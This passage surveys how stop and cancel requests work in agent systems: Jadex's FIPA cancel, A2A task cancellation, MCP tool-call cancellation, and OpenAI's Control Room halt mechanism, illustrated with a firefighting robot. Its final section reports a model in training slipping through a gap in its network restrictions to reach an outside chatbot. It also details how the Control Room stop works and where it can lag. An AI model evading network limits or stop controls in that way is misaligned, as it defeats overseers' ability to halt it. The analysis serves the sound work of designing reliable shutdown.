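Jadex, a Java-based BDI platform documented in the *Jadex User Guide* (Pokahr and Braubach 2007), separates ending a task from dealing with its consequences. It has ready-made support for FIPA's conversations, which it represents as goals. To ask r1 for something, the commander creates a goal for the exchange. According to Jadex's *Using Predefined Capabilities*, if the commander later drops that goal, the platform ends the exchange on the commander's side and sends FIPA's `cancel` to every participant. The commander's programmer therefore doesn't have to write a stop message.

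When the message reaches r1, the platform creates a goal called `cm_approve_cancel`, which contains the conversation's identifier, its protocol and the name of the agent that started it. A plan for this goal returns true or false and can add a reason. The documentation's example is a participant that has already done costly work and wants a reimbursement. A built-in plan approves every cancellation, so programmers need to write their own only if r1 should sometimes object.

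The conversation ends on r1's side whichever answer the plan gives, so r1 can object to the cancellation but can't refuse it. In FIPA's specification, a `failure` reply to the commander means that the cancellation did not succeed, whereas in Jadex it means that r1 has ended the conversation and has an objection. Jadex leaves any compensation to a separate conversation.

The conversation ends only when the plan for `cm_approve_cancel` returns, so a programmer could use that plan to close the valve first. A slow or faulty plan could also delay the end. If the commander gets no answer before a timeout, the protocol ends on the commander's side, though r1 may still be spraying.

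Whether the firefighting ends with the conversation depends on how r1 took up the task. An agent keeps a subgoal only while the plan that created it is running, so a firefighting subgoal should be dropped when its plan ends. A top-level goal doesn't depend on a plan this way, so if r1 had made `douse(south)` a top-level goal, it could acknowledge the cancellation and keep fighting the fire. By default, r1 would not have accepted the order through this mechanism, because the receiving side is off until the programmer sets a filter for the messages it should handle.

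Conditions offer another way to stop. Suppose r1 should fight the fire only while it believes `wanted(south)`. The programmer can attach this test in different places:

- As the context condition of a plan, it makes the platform abort the plan when the belief disappears and count it as failed, as Jadex's *Plans* explains. r1 may then try another plan.
- As the context condition of a goal, it suspends the goal for as long as the belief is missing, in the account of Harland and colleagues.
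- In reverse, as the goal's drop condition, it ends the goal when r1 no longer believes that anyone wants the fire out.

The drop condition is the right one for a principal who has changed their mind for good. It replaces the extra plans that relativised commitment needed in Jason.

Dropping a Jadex goal doesn't undo its effects. One built-in goal keeps an agent's entry in a directory of services and renews it before it expires. To remove the entry immediately, the programmer has to drop the goal and then delete the entry. If the programmer deleted the entry first, the goal would register the agent again.

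In Jadex, a plan can have Java methods for its success, failure or abortion, and its clean-up code can go in them. Harland and colleagues mention these methods, but they also write that aborting a goal in Jadex amounts to dropping it, and their comparison of platforms lists no abort method for Jadex. They may mean that Jadex doesn't coordinate clean-up across a tree of goals and plans, as their own design does, but they don't say so explicitly.

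### Clean-up on other platforms

The comparison covers GOAL, GORITE, JACK, Jason, Jadex and SPARK. All six platforms can drop a goal, but only SPARK has abort methods, which the 2007 paper had announced as a planned addition. JACK attaches clean-up to failed plans. GOAL has neither abort methods nor clean-up for failed plans. By default, its agents give up a goal only once they have achieved it, according to its home page.

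The table sets Jason and Jadex, which both have a message for stopping work, beside the CAN design, which has the fullest clean-up but leaves communication out:

| | Jason | Jadex | CAN with abort methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop message | `unachieve`, for any goal the sender can name | FIPA's `cancel`, for a conversation the sender started | None defined |
| Default response | Drops the matching goals and sends no reply | With the receiving side switched on, ends the conversation and acknowledges | Once the agent decides to abort, cleans up and drops the goal |
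| Can the receiver refuse? | Yes, in `socAcc` or a plan | No, though it can object | Left to the designer |
| Clean-up | In a plan that the programmer writes for the message | In a plan's Java methods, with compensation in a separate conversation | In abort methods, from the lowest plan upwards |

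## Cancel messages in protocols for language-model agents

Many newer agents have no plan library. A language model chooses the steps, and ordinary software carries them out. The software gives the model the conversation so far, the model outputs a tool call such as `drive(south)`, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. If r1 worked this way, the commander's order would be a line of text in a conversation, and there would be no stack from which an interpreter could remove `douse(south)`.

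Two protocols carry stop requests for language-model agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate work to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent's software to its tools. More than 150 organisations supported A2A after its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). In both protocols, the sender uses an identifier to specify which work to stop, much as Jadex identifies a conversation.

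### Cancelling a task in A2A

In A2A, the agent that gives an order is the client and the agent that receives it is the server. The server can answer directly with a message, or it can create a task, which is a record with a unique identifier and a state. To withdraw an order that has become a task, the client calls `CancelTask`. Version 1.0 of the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives this call three fields:

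```
id         identifier of the task          required
tenant     routing value, needed only if
           the server publishes one
metadata   any further information         optional
```

There is no field for a reason. The commander could put one in the metadata, but r1's software might not look for it there.

In A2A, the server tries to cancel the task and returns it with its updated state. This may fail because the task is already over or because the agent doesn't support cancellation at that stage. Until a task ends, it is submitted, working, or waiting for input or authentication. It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. An agent can reject a task partway through if it decides that it can't or won't continue, so the task's final state can show whether a robot gave up by itself or the commander called it off. A2A has no state for a task that is still stopping.

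If the task has already ended, the server returns `TaskNotCancelableError`. If the server can't find the task, has deleted it, or doesn't allow the client to access it, it returns `TaskNotFoundError`. Servers should not reveal which of these three reasons applies, so that outsiders can't find out what tasks exist. For example, a commander whose permission has expired gets the same error as one whose fire r1 put out last week, if the server has since deleted that task.

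Every server must reject requests without valid credentials and return an error to clients that lack permission. The specification gives the example of a client trying to access another user's task. But the server's operator sets the permissions and could let a safety officer cancel everybody's tasks. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists two broad permissions for Google's service, and the caller needs an access token with one of them to cancel a task. Either permission also lets the caller set up notifications about a task, so the list has no separate permissions for cancelling tasks and following them.

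A cancellation can also fail because it lacks a version label. A server must treat a request without one as version 0.3, and a server that supports only 1.0 must then return an error. In that case, r1 would keep working on the task.

### The fire order as a task

The commander first needs the task's identifier, which r1 creates and includes in its reply to the order. By default, r1 replies only when the task has ended or needs something from the client. A commander that uses the default would therefore learn the identifier too late to cancel a task that ran without interruption, unless it looked the task up with a separate call, `ListTasks`. It can avoid this by setting `returnImmediately` to true or by asking for a stream of updates, which starts with the task. (Elsewhere, the specification requires an immediate reply in every case, which contradicts the default.)

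With `returnImmediately` set on both orders, the exchange looks like this:

| Call | Reply | Tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Commander to r1: `SendMessage`, put out the fire on the south side | Task `t1`, working | `t1` on r1 |
| r1 to r2: `SendMessage`, bring a hose | Task `h1`, working | `t1` on r1, `h1` on r2 |
| Commander to r1: `CancelTask`, `t1` | Task `t1`, canceled or still working | `h1` unchanged |

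The calls are the same whether r1 is on its way or has opened the valve. If the water is running, r1's programmer has to choose when the task becomes `canceled`. That state is final, and any stream of updates must close when the task reaches it. If r1 reports `canceled` before closing the valve, it can't use the stream to report that the valve has stuck. It seems better to leave the task as `working` until the clean-up is over, so that the commander can follow the clean-up and `canceled` means that r1 has finished.

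The commander can't assume that r1 works this way. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* tells clients to expect no more updates on a task after a supported cancellation. *Cancel Agent Task*, from the documentation of the agent-building framework Agno, warns that `canceled` acknowledges the intent to cancel and does not prove that the worker has stopped. Under either description, a robot could stop reporting but keep spraying.

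r1 can also object. If people are still inside on the south side, it could move the task to the state for required input and ask the commander whether it should really leave.

If r1 puts the fire out while the cancellation is on its way, the commander gets `TaskNotCancelableError`. A robot that is coupling a hose and can't stop yet might return the same error, since the specification lists finished tasks only as examples of tasks that can't be canceled. The commander can tell the two cases apart by calling `GetTask`, which returns the task's current state, as long as r1 has not deleted the record.

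### Cancelling a tool call in MCP

r1's software might operate the valve through MCP, with r1 as the client and the valve controller as the server. Each tool call is a request with its own identifier. To cancel one, the client sends `notifications/cancelled` with that identifier and, if it likes, a reason that the receiver can log or display. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a server may send this notice only to end a subscription. The Model Context Protocol release of November 2025 let either side cancel a request.

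The server should stop processing the request, free the request's resources and send no response. It may ignore the notification if the request is unknown, already finished or impossible to cancel. None of these cases produces an error, because a notification has no reply.

This makes a late cancellation risky for r1. Suppose r1 cancels `open(v3)` just after the controller has opened the valve. The controller's response may already be on its way, but the client should ignore responses to requests it has cancelled, so r1 could continue as though the valve were shut. To be safe, its software has to check the valve with a new call. *Request cancellation stabilized* (2026) describes a similar notice in the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. In that protocol, however, the receiver can return a valid partial result, which gives the sender some information about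 what has been done.

When MCP runs over HTTP, the client cancels a request by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A lost radio link would therefore cancel r1's call to the valve controller, but not the commander's order, because an A2A task continues when a stream closes. MCP also recommends that the sender set a time limit for every request and cancel the request when the limit expires, so a long spraying action may end even though no one decided to stop it.

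For longer work, the server can answer a tool call with a task. The 2025 release included tasks in the core protocol, but the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks Extension*, a proposal based on implementers' experience, moved them to an optional extension. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, which sets out the extension's rules, requires a client to cancel a task with `tasks/cancel` and the task's identifier. The earlier notice does not apply to tasks.

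The server must acknowledge this request with an empty result, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The task may then stay `working` and later end as `completed`. The extension has no error for a task that the server can't or won't cancel. If the task has already finished, the server would presumably acknowledge the request and leave the state unchanged. The client may delete everything it has stored about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, though this would be unwise for a robot that has just asked someone to shut off the water.

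The server should also return an error if it doesn't know the identifier. It must return one if the client didn't declare support for the extension in the cancellation request itself, even if the client declared it in the original call.

The two MCP messages also don't cover every case. Suppose r1 cancels a tool call before receiving a response, while the server's reply, which contains a new task identifier, is already on its way. The server may ignore the notice because it has finished with the original request. The client should ignore the reply, but r1 has no other way to get the identifier, since the extension has no call for listing tasks. The work then continues and r1 cannot cancel it. A client could avoid this by reading the late reply anyway and sending `tasks/cancel`.

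The extension also lets servers treat the task identifier as a bearer token, so that anyone who has it can use it to cancel the task. It therefore requires identifiers that outsiders can't guess. r1 could give the commander control of a task by sending it the task's identifier. If r1 crashed without saving the identifier, nobody else could use it to stop the work.

### Task identifiers and goals

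An `unachieve` message names a goal, whereas `CancelTask` names the record of one order. The difference has several consequences for r1.

In A2A, the commander can't accidentally end the patrol by withdrawing `reach(south)`, as it could in Jason. Agents don't have to reveal their plans, and r1's individual steps have no task identifiers unless its programmer assigns them. For the same reason, the commander can't deliberately cancel a patrol that r1 started by itself and never made available to clients as a task.

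Unlike an `unachieve`, a cancellation can't arrive before the order it cancels, because the commander can't call `CancelTask` until r1 has created the task and returned its identifier. The commander therefore has to wait for r1's reply before it can cancel, which matters if the reply is slow. Agno's framework, however, can record some cancellations, including administrative ones, before a run starts.

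Repeating a cancellation is also safer when it names a task. Suppose the commander cancels `t1`, receives no answer, sends r1 back to the fire under a new task, `t2`, and then retries the first cancellation. The retry doesn't affect `t2`, whereas a repeated `unachieve` for `douse(south)` would drop the new goal as well as the old one, if r1 still had it.

But cancelling a task by its identifier is a poor way to keep r1 away from the south side. If the deputy has also ordered r1 there, that order is a separate task, and r1 may keep spraying after the commander cancels the first one. Cancelling by identifier resembles the version of Jason's default plan that drops only the sender's own goals. To stop all work on the fire, someone with access to both tasks has to find and cancel each of them. r1 might also return on its own initiative, for example because its model detects smoke during the patrol.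 Cancelling `t1` again would then do nothing, but a second `unachieve` could still match the goal by its content.

The hose request has its own task identifier, `h1`, which r2 created for r1, so the commander doesn't know it and may not have permission to use it. r1 could list `t1` as a related task when it asks for the hose, but the specification describes such references only as context. The rules for `CancelTask` don't extend a cancellation from one task to another, so r1 has to cancel `h1` itself. To do that, it must keep a record of the tasks it delegates, as the Jason program did for delegated goals.

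### The model, its tools and other agents

When the commander's cancellation reaches r1, the surrounding software receives it, and neither protocol requires that software to tell the model. A programmer can handle the request in at least three ways:

- The software stops calling the model. This resembles Jason's silent drop, and the model has no chance to close the valve.
- The software adds a note to the conversation that the commander has withdrawn the order, and lets the model take a few more steps. The model can then adapt the clean-up to the situation, but it may choose badly or carry on with the task.
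- The software runs a fixed routine that closes every valve r1 has opened and cancels its requests to other agents. This is closer to an abort method.

For a valve, the fixed routine seems the most dependable because it works even if the model has misinterpreted the order. But it covers only what the programmer anticipated, and a model that can choose its own tools may have done something else that needs undoing. The software could run the routine first and then prompt the model to check for anything left to undo.

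The commander can reach the model more directly by sending an ordinary message about the task, such as an instruction to close the valve and come back. A2A lets agents accept further messages until a task ends. A message can include more detail than `CancelTask`, but whether r1 stops then depends on how the model interprets it.

Cancelling a task without telling the model can cause trouble later. A2A groups related tasks under a context identifier, and an agent may keep the conversation history for the whole group. `CancelTask` is not one of the messages in this history. Unless r1's software adds a note, the model may begin its next task with the fire order still in its conversation and no sign that the commander withdrew it. The model might reasonably infer that it should finish the job. The history would work much like a belief that survives `.drop_desire`.

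The rules for `CancelTask` do not require r1 to cancel its calls to the valve controller, so r1's software has to send those cancellations through MCP. Even then, "stop processing" does not mean restoring the previous state, and a controller that stops halfway through `open(v3)` may leave the valve half open. If r1's program ends, its open HTTP connections close and the server must treat those calls as cancelled, but a tool call that has become an MCP task can continue.

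Agno's *Cancel Team Task* extends the warning about the `canceled` status to groups of agents. To know whether the whole team has stopped, a principal would need a report from each member, or from a coordinator that has waited for all of them.

These calls are easier to check than FIPA's `cancel`, which is formally defined in terms of the sender's intentions. An observer can see whether the server returned a task or an error without knowing what either agent believes. This answers part of Singh's objection to message standards based on mental states. But his complaint about rules of order still applies, because two servers can both follow the protocol even if one reports `canceled` when its robot has closed the valve and the other reports it while its robot is still spraying.

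### A halt outside the agent's control

All of these messages rely on the receiver's software to carry out the stop. OpenAI has built a central system for its research models that doesn't depend on the receiver's software. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, says the system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI had introduced the system earlier that month in *Control Room*.

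An incident in September shows why such a system might be useful. A model in training used a gap in its network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The article adds that OpenAI's announcement did not explicitly link Control Room to this incident.

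Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how a stop works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code gets an identifier from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier, and Control Room marks the job as terminated.
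5. The engines refuse the job's later requests.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, which temporarily stores earlier permissions so that the engines don't have to query Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. It put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often, whereas nearly all jobs use the same few engines. A bug in a job's code therefore shouldn't prevent the stop. OpenAI also continuously searches for engines started without the check, as Diario TI reports.

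The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the instruction. In the September incident, most of the delay came after the alarm, when staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped. A faster switch would not have resolved their uncertainty, but an automatic instruction from the monitor could have made it unnecessary for them to decide.

Unlike A2A and MCP's task cancellation, Control Room also requires a job to have continuing permission to run. If the commander's `CancelTask` gets lost, r1 goes on working, whereas if Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request until it is working again. This makes it harder to escape a stop by disabling Control Room, but a fault in Control Room could halt all the research that depends on it. When OpenAI announced the system on 9 November, this rule already covered all research jobs with its most advanced models, and the company planned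 to extend it to the remaining research jobs within days. Control Room does not cover the models that OpenAI serves to customers, whose deployments the company can shut down by other means.

If r1's model ran behind a similar check, r1 could not refuse the stop, whereas a Jason robot can do so with `killAcc`. The same stop would reach r2 if its model used the same job identifier, but not if r2 belonged to another organisation with its own engines. The stop would also prevent r1's model from choosing any clean-up. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own process may keep running after its permission ends. A spraying command already under way could therefore continue, but r1's ordinary software could also close the valve if the programmer had written that routine to need no further output from the model.
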